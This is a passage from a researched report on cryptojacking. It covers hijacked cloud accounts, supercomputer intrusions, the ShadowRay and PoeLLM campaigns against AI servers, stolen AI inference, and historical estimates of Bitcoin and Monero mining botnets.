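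| Ukrainian suspect, from 2021 | about two years, 1,500 accounts | over a million in total | unknown | over $2 million |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | eight months, at least five accounts | tens of thousands in total | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million |

Only the Parks case has figures for the value of both the computing and the coins. Parks earned about $1 for every $3.50 of computing, a far better return than the $1 for every $53 that Sysdig calculated for TeamTNT. The most likely reason is that Parks could mine Ether on graphics processors while cryptocurrency prices were high, whereas Sysdig's figure is for mining Monero on ordinary processors. If prosecutors counted what the providers charged rather than list prices, any discounts on the machines would also have improved his return.

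The two ratios allow a rough guess at the missing figures. The Ukrainian suspect's $2 million in coins would have taken between $7 million and $106 million of computing, or $4,700 to $71,000 per hijacked account. The $500,000 of computing in the USAID case would have produced between $9,400 and $143,000 in coins. The true amount is probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because by 2024 nobody could mine Ether any more.

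The bills in the takeover cases were extra charges for machines the thieves had started, unlike most of TeamTNT's $430,000. How much the customers finally paid is less clear, because a provider may cancel some or all of the charges.

### How often intruders mine, and how soon they start

Google began publishing figures on what intruders do in its customers' cloud systems with Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021). Of 50 recently hijacked machines in that first edition, 86 percent were mining cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021). Google Cloud's *H1 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) put the share at 65.4 percent for 2023, and its *H2 2024 Threat Horizons Report* (2024) put it at 58.8 percent for the first half of 2024.

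The samples may be too small to establish this apparent decline. The shares in the 2024 chart are 58.8, 23.5, 11.8 and 5.9 percent, which match 10, 4, 2 and 1 out of 17. If Google had only 17 incidents (a multiple of 17 would give the same percentages), the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way, and the drop from 65 to 59 percent could easily be chance. The figures also cover every kind of intrusion. Many began with a weak password on a single machine, which gives a thief that machine but not necessarily the right to rent more.

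More recent editions emphasize mining less. In the edition for the first half of 2025, 62 percent of incidents involved intruders moving further through the victim's cloud, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that intruders were after data in 73 percent of the cloud incidents that Google's response teams handled in late 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier mining shares, because those teams worked across all the major clouds. Companies are also more likely to call in specialists for stolen data than for a miner.

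Google's early data also showed how quickly mining could start. ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers* (2021) reports that in 58 percent of the mining cases whose timing Google could reconstruct, the miner was on the machine within 22 seconds of the compromise. Google concluded that a script must have installed it. Renting a whole fleet takes longer, ten minutes in the Amazon case and three hours in the Azure case, but a worm may need weeks to spread.

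Thieves can get into cloud accounts quickly. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* mentions an earlier Palo Alto Networks finding that a thief spent two years collecting Amazon keys that programmers had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. The thief took the keys within minutes of their being posted and used them to rent machines for mining. In late 2025, Google saw intruders installing XMRig about 48 hours after a serious flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed. By then, software flaws had overtaken weak passwords as the most common way into Google customers' systems.

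### How providers respond

Providers put much of their effort into making accounts harder to steal. Google requires a second proof of identity from all administrators, and Microsoft began phasing in the same rule for Azure in 2024. This would probably have stopped the USAID intruder, who had only a guessed password. A second proof does less against stolen keys, which programs use without a person signing in, and nothing against someone like Parks, who was the real owner of his accounts. To stop someone like him, a provider has to check whether the customer's business exists, and neither of Parks's providers did.

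Quotas limit the damage when a thief gets in. Microsoft advises customers to give up quota they don't use, and its investigators treat unexpected quota increases as one of the first signs of an attack. Other warning signs are an employee who has never rented a machine suddenly renting many, a company using graphics processors for the first time, and machines appearing in unfamiliar regions. Providers also look for mining itself, as AWS does by checking customers' network traffic for contact with known mining domains.

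In all three takeover cases described above, the provider raised the alarm. Providers have the advantage of being able to compare customers. Amazon's engineers recognised the 2025 campaign when they saw the same methods in several accounts, each of which might have looked like a busy customer's on its own. Google also has a financial reason to look for mining attacks, since it offers to reimburse customers of its premium security service for those the service fails to detect.

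If every other check fails, the customer can still discover the theft from the bill. A customer who sets a spending alert may learn of it within hours, and one who doesn't will see it on the next invoice, usually within a month. How soon the customer reacts depends on the size of the theft relative to their normal spending. A company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services could easily miss an extra $10,000, but at $3 an hour that pays for fewer than five A100s running around the clock. A thousand A100s would add over $2 million a month and triple the bill.

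None of the five cases includes a record of how long a single stolen account kept mining. The closest figure is the seven-week average for Parks, who had persuaded his providers to wait for payment. A reasonable estimate for a large fleet on an ordinary stolen account is days or a few weeks. Parks and the Ukrainian suspect mined for much longer by moving to other accounts, but they had to set up the machines again each time.

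## Supercomputers, graphics processors and AI servers

Charles Parks and the thieves on Azure got graphics processors by renting them. Other thieves have broken into powerful systems that were already running. They broke into academic supercomputing centres in 2020 and, since late 2023, into the servers and clusters that companies use for AI. Some of these systems were very large, including a cluster of more than a thousand machines. But most of the thieves ran the same Monero miner that they would have put on any small server, and ran it on the CPUs. Some thieves now use AI servers for AI instead of mining, by sending requests to a model that somebody else is running or paying for. This often requires no malware.

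### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh shut down ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, after reporting intruders on its login nodes. Other centres took systems offline within days. According to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*, the Leibniz computing centre in Bavaria disconnected a cluster from the internet, the Jülich research centre shut down three systems (JURECA, JUDAC and JUWELS), and the technical university in Dresden shut down its Taurus system. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*, a news report from the same week, also covers incidents in Switzerland and a rumoured one in Spain.

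The supercomputers ARCHER and JUWELS had about 120,000 processor cores each, according to *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026). James Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, where intruders got into Balena, a smaller supercomputer with 3,000 cores.

The intruders moved between centres with stolen logins. Researchers often have accounts on several supercomputers and connect to them with SSH keys, files that replace a password. A hijacked account may contain the keys and a list of the other machines its owner uses. Davenport told the university that there was strong evidence of the attack in Germany before it reached Britain, and that it had probably come in through ARCHER.

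The evidence of mining comes from outside the centres. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research data centres, blamed two possibly related incidents on a malicious group that wanted academic machines for "CPU mining", meaning mining on ordinary processors. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the intruders were logging in from three already compromised networks. CryptoSlate reported that some of the hijacked machines mined Monero while others relayed the traffic, and that one miner ran only at night. Cado Security, which examined the malware, thought the intruders had probably installed a Monero miner after gaining full control of a machine.

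No university confirmed this. Edinburgh said that reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining were incorrect, and The Block corrected its article *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) accordingly. EGI (2020) said that mining malware had affected European research computers "in some instances" and that there was no evidence of a problem at its own data centres. So somebody probably mined on academic machines that spring, but there is no good evidence of mining on any of the famous supercomputers.

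Davenport and others at Bath doubted that mining was the real motive and thought the mining might be camouflage, though Davenport doesn't suggest for what. Bath found that the intruders had made preparations on Balena, but it had no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. Edinburgh found no sign that the intruders had affected research or personal data. Six years later, Davenport wrote that the academic community still didn't know how the intruders had gained full control.

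One supercomputer could have outmined Smominru, a botnet of half a million Windows computers. If each of ARCHER's cores had made 400 attempts per second (400 H/s) under RandomX, somewhat less than the desktop chips in the RandomX documentation, the whole machine would have reached 48 million H/s. Smominru reached 3.6 million H/s in 2018 under the older algorithm, which corresponds to about 36 million H/s under RandomX.

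However, getting onto a login node doesn't give a thief much computing power. A login node is an ordinary server where researchers prepare their work before a scheduling program sends it to the rest of the machine. One with 48 cores would mine at about 19,000 H/s. To use the rest of the machine's cores, the intruders would have had to submit jobs to the queue under a real researcher's name. The centre's staff could have seen those jobs, which would also have used up the researcher's allowance. On Balena, no job could run for longer than a week.

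The centres learned of the intrusions largely from each other. Jülich told the German office of the manufacturer Cray, which told its British counterpart, which told the ARCHER team. At Bath, the supercomputer's manager forwarded an email about ARCHER late on 11 May, with a subject line that Davenport calls weak, and staff began to investigate the next afternoon. Their own messages about the incident were going to spam. On 13 May they concluded that someone had broken into Balena too and took it offline until 22 May. Bath later treated everyone who had used the machine since 3 May as exposed, so the intruders may have been there for ten days. Davenport's account does not suggest that anyone noticed an unusual load, and supercomputer processors are normally busy.

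### ShadowRay

Companies that train or run AI models often use clusters too, and some leave them open to the internet. Many of these clusters run Ray, an open-source program that divides AI work among machines. Anyone who can reach Ray's control channel can submit jobs to the cluster without a password. Ray's developers intend it for closed networks and don't accept that the lack of a password requirement is a flaw, so there is no fixed version.

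In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that thieves had been using open Ray clusters since late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. Oligo named the weakness they exploited ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) calls this campaign the first known to exploit AI workloads. It also describes a later campaign by different thieves, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024.

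The largest cluster in the 2025 campaign had more than a thousand machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz value it at over $3 million a year in one part of their report and $4 million in another. These are rental prices, not the thieves' earnings. For 1,000 machines, $3 million a year is about 34 cents an hour each. Renting one A100 graphics processor costs $3 to $4 an hour, according to the same report. A thousand machines with an A100 each would therefore cost at least $26 million a year to rent, so most of this cluster must have been ordinary servers.

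Lumelsky and Elbaz published no hash rate for the cluster, but it can be roughly estimated. A server that rents for 34 cents an hour might manage 2,000 to 5,000 H/s. The miners occupied about 60 percent of the machines, for a total of 1.2 to 3 million H/s. At the Monero network's hash rate in October 2025, that would have earned 0.1 to 0.2 XMR a day, while the rent on the same machines was about $5,000 a day.

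The thieves' program was written to count a cluster's processors and take 60 percent of them, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as an attempt to avoid notice. On the large cluster, the thieves ran the machines they took at 100 percent, instead of throttling each miner, and left the others to the owner. The average load would have looked moderate, but anyone who checked a single hijacked machine would have seen its processor fully in use.

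The thieves were much less discreet in other parts of the operation. They stopped rival miners, blocked the pools those miners used, and sometimes shut down the owner's programs. They also used hijacked clusters to search for more open clusters and to flood other servers, possibly including rival mining pools, with traffic.

It is harder to tell how much the thieves used the graphics processors. On one cluster of A100s, Oligo saw 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the chips as idle. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a hidden miner was running there. That is possible, but a model the owner had loaded but wasn't using would look the same, and 23.9 gigabytes is a lot for a miner. There is better evidence from the campaign's second phase, which began on 10 November. The thieves then installed Rigel, a miner made for graphics processors, and had an address at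 a mining pool for Zano, a small cryptocurrency. So they clearly meant to mine on graphics chips, though nobody has reported how many they used or what they earned.

They became the largest of just over 100 miners at one pool, but this is weak evidence of a large operation, since a pool with so few members may have very little total computing power.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of open Ray servers at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. But a caption in their report describes the increase as tenfold, which would mean about 20,000 earlier. Some of the 230,000 are decoys, and Oligo confirmed only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already hijacked.

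The thieves recovered from shutdowns even faster than Smominru's operators had. They kept their software on the code-hosting site GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they were back under a new name within two hours.

The thieves could have taken more valuable things than processor time. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, AI models and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the thieves had copied database passwords, but don't report that anyone took or ran a model.

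### AI servers in 2026

Many of the hijacked machines that news reports call AI servers lack the expensive graphics processors the term suggests. LiteLLM, the program involved in several of the 2026 cases, is a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models. Those models usually run somewhere else, so LiteLLM needs only an ordinary server. Ollama runs models on the machine where it is installed, but it can work without a graphics processor, though more slowly.

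Both programs were targets of PoeLLM, malware that hijacked more than 3,400 servers between April and October 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, discovered it in June while investigating attacks on a different product. A hijacked machine had contacted an unfamiliar server and then started scanning the internet for new victims. Most of the 3,400 servers were running LiteLLM or Ollama, according to *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026). Hundreds of others ran a document converter or a software development tool, neither of which is related to AI.

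The malware's name comes from a poem that its operator posted on GitHub. Four words in the poem encode the address of the command server, and the operator can move the whole botnet to a new server by changing them. The operator had done this 11 times by October. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs says that nobody would have had reason to suspect the poem without seeing the malware that read it.

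The figure of 3,400 servers covers the whole campaign. Antipov (2026), in *Поэзия*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that the botnet had almost 800 machines active on its busiest day. Reaching 3,400 in the six months from mid-April would take an average of 19 new servers a day. At that rate, infections would have to last about six weeks for 800 to be active at once. Because 800 was the peak, the typical infection was probably shorter, unless Lumen missed many of the active machines.

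PoeLLM installed the miners XMRig and Iron, both connected to the mining service Kryptex. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* quotes Lumen's finding that contact with Kryptex, which first showed Lumen what the victims had in common, was the main link between the first 900. If all 800 active machines were mining Monero at the 500 to 2,000 H/s of a typical small server, the botnet ran at 0.4 to 1.6 million H/s. That is at most 0.02 percent of the Monero network's speed in October 2026 and would earn less than 0.1 XMR a day.

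English also described the botnet as a "private army of AI-enabled proxies" and said that the operator might be able to abuse the models on victims' servers. Black Lotus Labs had seen the operator only mining and looking for new victims, and was still investigating whether there was anything else.

In June 2026 the security company Darktrace caught a miner on a single LiteLLM server that a customer was renting from Amazon. The server downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file from an address that seemed to host XMRig, and within minutes it began contacting a mining pool. Darktrace had no records from the machine itself and couldn't confirm how the miner had started, according to KBI Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, but the network traffic alone showed that something was wrong. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are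 being hijacked* that the server, an AI gateway, was connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Any graphics or AI chips that answered the customer's requests were therefore in Amazon's data centres, where the miner couldn't reach them.

Microsoft (2026) described three further break-ins that August. The thieves installed Monero miners on a LiteLLM server and on a server running Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. On both, they adjusted the processor to suit RandomX and collected passwords and keys. The third case, discussed below, involved no mining.

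Some infections have lasted much longer. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 98 servers running OpenWebUI, a chat page for AI models, that anyone could use without logging in. Thieves had already taken over 45 of them, and the researchers saw signs of compromise on 33. Some had been running miners and password-stealing malware for more than a year, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers stayed up*. A year may be unusually long, because owners who leave a server open to everyone are probably less likely than most to check what it is doing.

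Thieves have also written miners specifically for Ollama servers. Akamai describes one that mined Monero with no more than half the processor's capacity and sent its traffic through other hijacked machines, which makes it harder to block. Another appeared in November 2026, in new versions of a program that protects miners from rivals and keeps them running. The new versions offer Ollama servers a fake AI model that installs a miner, according to Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's Claude. Like PoeLLM, the program finds its command server by reading a poem, so the two could share an author, or one could have copied the other.

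The internet-scanning company Censys reported a mining campaign in 2026 against ComfyUI, a program for generating images. Most people run ComfyUI on a graphics card, so thieves are much more likely to find one by targeting ComfyUI than by targeting LiteLLM.

| Case | Machines | Hardware the miners used |
|---|---|---|
| Academic centres, 2020 | unknown | processors |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | many clusters, one with over 1,000 machines | processors; in the second phase, from 10 November, also graphics chips |
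| PoeLLM, 2026 | over 3,400 in total, nearly 800 at once | processors, at least for XMRig |
| LiteLLM server seen by Darktrace, 2026 | 1 | probably processors |
| LiteLLM and Kestra servers seen by Microsoft, 2026 | 2 | processors |
| OpenWebUI servers | at least 45 | unknown |
| Ollama miner seen by Akamai | unknown | processors |

The preference for processors makes sense financially. Graphics chips mine Monero poorly and can no longer mine Ether, which Parks's chips mined in 2021. A thief who wants to use one now has to mine a small currency, where adding a lot of computing power quickly raises the difficulty. XMRig also runs on nearly any server. For someone who breaks into thousands of machines automatically, one program that works almost everywhere is probably worth more than a second one that works on a few.

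### Stealing the use of AI models

A graphics chip that is nearly useless for mining Monero can still be good at the job its owner bought it for, such as inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. The program is already installed and the model loaded, so a thief can steal inference just by sending requests. Thieves mainly get access by finding a server that answers anyone or by stealing a key to somebody's paid account with an AI company.

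Open servers are easy to find. The security company SentinelOne and Censys counted about 175,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet. These are potential targets, and many may be of little use to a thief. Some are home computers, and a thief can use only the models the owner has installed, at the speed the owner's hardware allows. Far fewer than 175,000 of the servers can run a particular large model.

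A thief with a stolen key faces none of those limits. The model runs in the AI company's data centre, so the thief can get answers from a leading model without using the victim's hardware. This makes gateways attractive targets. A LiteLLM server may hold the keys to its owner's accounts with several AI companies, along with the extra keys it issues to the owner's staff and programs. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the thief collected both kinds of key and installed a miner.

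In Microsoft's third case, the thief broke into a server running RAGFlow, which lets AI models search a company's documents, and altered it to send the thief a copy of any AI account key that someone entered. Microsoft saw no miner. The thief could run programs on the server and could presumably have installed one, but seems to have cared only about the keys. The security company Wiz has seen a similar change in priorities. According to Antipov (2026), in *Исследователи заглянули в тёмную сторону ИИ и увидели рабочий криминальный конвейер*, its researchers found that attackers were no longer satisfied with putting a miner on an open AI service, and were extracting keys from running programs and checking which models were available.

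Thieves can use the stolen inference themselves or sell it. The company Pillar Security reported that a criminal network it calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar looks for AI servers without a password and sells cheap access to them. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which reposted an article about the report, gives phishing emails and deepfakes as examples of what the buyers produce.

Nobody has published the network's income, but a rough comparison shows why resale could be more attractive than mining. Sysdig's figures for TeamTNT imply that a thief who mines Monero makes about two cents from each dollar's worth of rented computing. Someone who resold stolen inference at a tenth of the normal price would make ten cents, if customers kept the hardware busy. Parks made almost 30 cents from mining, but mostly under conditions that ended when Ether mining did. Resale is harder, however, because a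 mining pool buys any amount of work at any hour, whereas a reseller has to find customers and replace failed servers and keys quickly enough to keep them.

Counts of attacks don't establish how common this is. The security company GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026, from two campaigns. One tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, and peaked over Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. GreyNoise thought this was probably the work of security researchers or people hunting for flaws to report for a reward, because it used their usual tools. The other was a huge scan. If the first campaign peaked at only about 840 sessions a day, the scan must account for most of the total. A reseller can use a scan to build a list of servers, but the scan doesn't show that anybody later used them.

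The load from stolen inference looks like normal use because each request goes to the program that the owner installed, keeps the graphics chip busy for perhaps a few seconds and returns some text. It leaves no suspicious file for antivirus software to find, whereas a miner is an extra program that keeps a processor busy for days and regularly contacts a pool. The owner may see more requests than usual, at odd hours or from unfamiliar addresses, but only if the server keeps records and somebody reads them. MEXC's article points out that home servers give criminals a second kind of cover, because a message that passes through one seems to come from an ordinary person.

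When thieves use a stolen key, the work happens in the AI company's data centre, so the owner can't detect it from a slow computer. The owner is most likely to notice the bill. Removing the malware doesn't stop the thieves, because the key works from anywhere until the owner cancels it.

Stolen inference is also much harder for outsiders to measure than mining, because it leaves no pool records to look up. A reseller's customers pay privately, and only the server's owner or the AI company has any record of the requests. Even the owner may be unable to tell the stolen requests from legitimate ones afterwards.

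Microsoft advises companies to give each team its own key with a spending limit. A thief who steals a key can then spend only what is left of that team's budget.

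## How much computing power was extracted in all

Researchers have tried to estimate totals for illicit Bitcoin mining in 2012 and 2013 and illicit Monero mining from 2014 to early 2019. The most useful figure is from mid-2018, when the Monero wallets known from malware had a combined hash rate of 19.5 million H/s. That was about 4 percent of the network, or the output of 100,000 to 490,000 ordinary computers running day and night. No comparable figure exists for any later year, and nobody can add up the stolen AI answers described in the previous section, because the payments for them are private.

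### Bitcoin botnets before Monero

Thieves who mined Bitcoin were easier to track than those who mine Monero, because anyone can look up what a Bitcoin address has received and where the coins came from. Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues used these public records in *Botcoin* (2014), the first large study of Bitcoin-mining botnets. Huang's *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities* (2017) reprints the study in full.

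The researchers ran malware on isolated test machines, watched for mining traffic, and found over 2,000 programs that mined bitcoins. They extracted the account names these programs used at mining pools, and some pool operators disclosed which Bitcoin addresses they had paid. An address can receive coins for many reasons, so the researchers counted only payments that matched the payout patterns of known pools. They also looked for transactions that spent coins from several addresses at once, since one person normally controls all of those addresses.

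The headline total was about 4,500 bitcoins, worth $118,000 when the botnets received them. It leaves out three operations for which the researchers had only rough figures from pool operators. The largest of these, DLoad.asia, mined an estimated 10,000 bitcoins. Including all three raises the total to 14,979 bitcoins, but DLoad.asia's share adds only about $10,000, because a bitcoin was worth around a dollar at the time. (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil later valued the 4,500 bitcoins at $3.2 million, using a 2014 price.)

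From May 2012 to the summer of 2013, the botnets that Huang tracked never earned more than a combined 0.4 percent of the new bitcoins in a day. The fastest was FeodalCash, which paid other criminals to install its miner on computers they had already hijacked. It peaked at almost 250 billion hashes per second (H/s). That would take about 62,500 low-end PCs at 4 million H/s each, or fewer computers if many had graphics cards, which the miner could also use.

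In a botnet called BMControl, about 8 percent of the infected computers seem to have done nearly all the work, much like the estimated 7 percent for Smominru. Figures from an antivirus company imply that about 204,000 computers were infected. The infected machines fetched their settings from a public web page with a visitor counter, which Huang used to estimate that only about 16,000 were online each day. Those machines averaged 3.75 million H/s, close to the full speed of a low-end PC. The comparison with Smominru is rough because the counter readings are from August 2013, when BMControl had already switched from Bitcoin to another currency.

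### ZeroAccess and its electricity bill

ZeroAccess was one of the largest botnets of its time, with about 1.9 million computers in August 2013. Its operators used some to mine bitcoins and others for click fraud, which is faking clicks on advertisements to collect money from advertisers.

Huang found one ZeroAccess wallet at Eligius, a pool that published its members' hash rates. The wallet had received 486 bitcoins, worth about $8,300. Its hash rate averaged around 3 billion hashes per second over a year and peaked near 20 billion in February 2013. That peak equals the full output of 5,000 to 13,000 ordinary PCs. The botnet probably had other wallets. It had mined through proxies before it used Eligius, and Huang had examined only 976 of the more than 100,000 ZeroAccess programs that antivirus companies had collected.

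The security company Symantec (2013) published a much larger figure, based on a test with an old office desktop. The machine mined at 1.5 million H/s and drew 76 watts more than when idle. Over a year it would have earned 41 cents. Symantec then assumed that all 1.9 million computers in the botnet were like this one and mined around the clock. Each day they would have produced $2,165 worth of bitcoins and used $560,887 worth of electricity, or about $259 of electricity for every dollar earned.

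ZeroAccess was not doing the mining that Symantec assumed, because its operators had removed the mining program in April 2013, according to CoinDesk's *Why ZeroAccess botnet stopped bitcoin mining* (2013). Symantec's assumptions also imply a rate of 2.85 trillion hashes per second, about 140 times the highest rate that Huang saw. Even that would have been less than 0.3 percent of the Bitcoin network's hash rate by October 2013. Symantec also wrongly says that the botnet would use more energy than the 2,484-megawatt plant at Moss Landing in California could produce, but 3,458 megawatt-hours a day is an average of 144 megawatts, or 6 percent of the plant's capacity.

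Huang estimated that the Eligius wallet took $19,710 of electricity to mine about $8,000 of bitcoins, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Symantec's ratio is roughly a hundred times as high. Its old desktop used nearly seven times as much electricity per attempt as the PC Huang assumed, and it priced electricity 60 percent higher. Most of the remaining tenfold difference arose because, by autumn 2013, specialised chips had made each attempt on an ordinary processor worth far less.

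Vikram Thakur of Symantec told CoinDesk that the operators had probably dropped mining because click fraud paid better. Symantec thought click fraud could bring in tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas mining would have earned less than $800,000 even if every computer had taken part. Thakur said no mining had happened since April, but Huang found the Eligius wallet still active in November at just under 1 billion H/s. A few hundred computers that never received the update could have produced that rate.

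### The 2019 census of Monero miners

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil made the most complete count of mining malware so far. They started with 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and found 1.2 million related to mining. About 104,000 of these contained a wallet address or another account name.

The researchers next worked out which wallets belonged together. They grouped samples into a "campaign" if the samples paid the same wallet, came from the same server or parent program, or used the same proxy. They also grouped samples that reached a pool through the same alias, a domain name the thief had set up to disguise the pool's address. Then they added up what the pools had paid each campaign.

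They found payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns, totalling 740,927 XMR. That was 4.37 percent of all the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million.

| XMR earned | Campaigns | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 90% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 7% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 2% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 1% |

In the paper's table, which is used here, 90 percent of campaigns earned less than 100 XMR, although the paper's text gives 99 percent. A few thieves earned most of the money, with the ten largest campaigns taking 441,305 XMR, or 60 percent of the total.

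The number of malware samples was a poor guide to earnings. One campaign with six known samples earned 23,300 XMR, while another with about 12,000 samples didn't make the top ten. Checking a single pool would also have been misleading, because 97 percent of the campaigns that earned over 1,000 XMR used more than one pool.

The total in coins doesn't translate directly into computing power. Five of the top ten campaigns mined about 145,000 XMR, a fifth of all the coins in the census, but those coins were worth only about $550,000, or 1 percent of the dollar total. Most were mined when Monero cost a few dollars at most and few people were mining it, so each coin took much less computation.

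Mining all 740,927 XMR at the difficulty of spring 2018 would have taken a computer running at 100 H/s about 2.9 million years. The thieves probably used far less computing than that, because they mined so many of the coins earlier, when each one took less computation.

### Freebuf, the largest campaign

The Freebuf campaign earned 163,756 XMR from June 2016 to April 2019, when it was still active. This was 22 percent of the census total and worth about $20 million. The network issued roughly 4.6 million XMR in that period, so Freebuf's average share was about 3.6 percent, six times Smominru's share in January 2018. However, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil warn that a campaign can include several thieves who rented the same infrastructure.

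MineXMR banned two of Freebuf's seven wallets in October 2018. By then, one had received 362.6 XMR from 5,352 internet addresses and the other 1,283.7 XMR from 8,099. These two wallets account for only 1 percent of Freebuf's earnings, so they are weak evidence of its peak size.

The two wallets' earnings allow a rough check on how hard the machines were working. If the wallets earned everything between Monero's algorithm change that April and the ban, they received about 9 XMR a day. That would have taken about 1.4 million H/s, or roughly 100 H/s per address, which is close to USA-138's 96 H/s per address and more than ten times Smominru's average per infected host. If they earned some of it before the algorithm change, the rate was lower.

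### Why the dollar totals disagree

Unit 42 did a similar count in June 2018 and arrived at $144 million, about two and a half times the census figure of $58 million. The coin totals were much closer, at 798,613 XMR for Unit 42 and 740,927 XMR for the census.

Unit 42 valued every coin at $180, no matter when it was mined. Its conclusion gives a higher total, $175 million, apparently because it used a price of $220 there. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the price on the day of each payment if the pool published the date, and otherwise an average of $54. For one wallet with about 32,886 XMR in both studies, Unit 42's method gives $5.9 million and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's gives $53,000.

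The census figure is the better estimate of what the stolen computing was worth at the time, though either figure could be closer to what the thieves received.

The earlier study found more coins partly because some pool records seem to have disappeared. The two highest-earning wallets in Unit 42's list also appear in the later study, each with about 5,000 XMR less. A wallet's total earnings can't go down, so the later study must be missing some payments, perhaps because a pool had closed or deleted old data.

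Unit 42 also recorded the wallets' mining speed at the time, the 19.5 million H/s given at the start of this section. It called this roughly 2 percent of the Monero network, but the share was probably about 4.2 percent, because the network was running at 462 million H/s that spring. Unit 42's estimate that the wallets would earn $30,443 a day gives nearly the same share. At $220 per coin, that is 138 XMR, or about 4.3 percent of the coins the network issued each day.

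Including Coinhive's 1.18 percent, hijacked computers and browsers supplied between 5 and 6 percent of the network's hash rate, or about 25 million H/s. An ordinary computer produced 40 to 200 H/s, so this equaled the output of 125,000 to 625,000 ordinary computers at full load. The real total was higher, because these figures leave out unknown wallets and pools that kept their records private.

The malware wallets earned $30,443 a day, or about $11 million a year. This total for all known mining malware worldwide was about a ninth of the $100 million that Talos had projected earlier in 2018, when Monero's price was higher.

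### What happened when Monero changed its algorithm

Monero changed its mining algorithm on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019. After each change, thieves had to update the miners on all their hijacked machines or stop earning. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported that about 72 percent of campaigns stopped after the first change, 89 percent after the second and 97 percent after the third, and suggested that more frequent changes could discourage thieves.

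These percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of all 2,235 campaigns, including any that had ended years before. A fairer measure is how many of the campaigns active after one change were gone after the next:

| Algorithm change | Campaigns active afterwards | Drop since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | about 617 | not known |
| October 2018 | about 239 | 61% |
| March 2019 | about 78 | 67% |

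Many of these campaigns might have ended even without the algorithm change. Most small campaigns lasted less than a year, and Monero's price fell from $400 in early January 2018 to an average of $92 late that year. At least 445 campaigns started in 2018 and were not active after 6 April. The algorithm change may have ended them, or small campaigns may often fail within weeks.

The March 2019 figure is the least reliable because the data end in April. The researchers acknowledge that some thieves may simply have been slow to update.

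The largest campaigns provide better evidence. Five of the top ten stopped in April 2018, including three that had been running since September 2014. It is unlikely that all five stopped that month for unrelated reasons. The three older ones may have had the same owner, since they started and stopped in the same months and each used a single wallet, but the timing still suggests that the change stopped them.

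Campaigns that earned more were more likely to survive. Among those that earned 100 to 1,000 XMR in total, 27 percent were active after the October change, compared with 9 percent of those that earned less. This may be partly because a thief who controls a botnet can send out a new miner, while someone who paid a botnet owner to install one has to pay again. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because a campaign that survives longer has more time to earn.

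After each change, outdated miners could keep running on victims' computers without earning any coins, as may have happened with Retadup. Estimates based on coins earned therefore understate how much computing power the victims lost in those periods.

Monero's switch to RandomX in November 2019 ended these twice-yearly changes. A move to RandomX v2, which developers were testing in early 2026, would repeat the experiment.

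### The cases side by side

The table below converts each hash rate into the number of ordinary machines needed to produce it running at full load all day. The assumed rates per machine are 1.5 to 4 million H/s for Bitcoin, 40 to 200 H/s for Monero's older CryptoNight algorithm, and 500 to 2,000 H/s for RandomX. For the ShadowRay cluster, the table uses the number of servers the miners occupied.

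| Case | Algorithm | Hosts counted | Hash rate (H/s) | Share of network | Machines at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, one wallet, February 2013 peak | Bitcoin | 1.9 million in the whole botnet | 20 billion | under 0.4% | 5,000–13,000 |
| FeodalCash, 2013 peak | Bitcoin | unknown | 250 billion | under 0.4% | 63,000–167,000 |
| Smominru, January 2018 | CryptoNight | 526,000 | 3.6 million | 0.6% | 18,000–90,000 |
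| Coinhive, spring 2018 | CryptoNight | 58,000–292,000 browsers at a time | 5.5 million | 1.18% | 28,000–138,000 |
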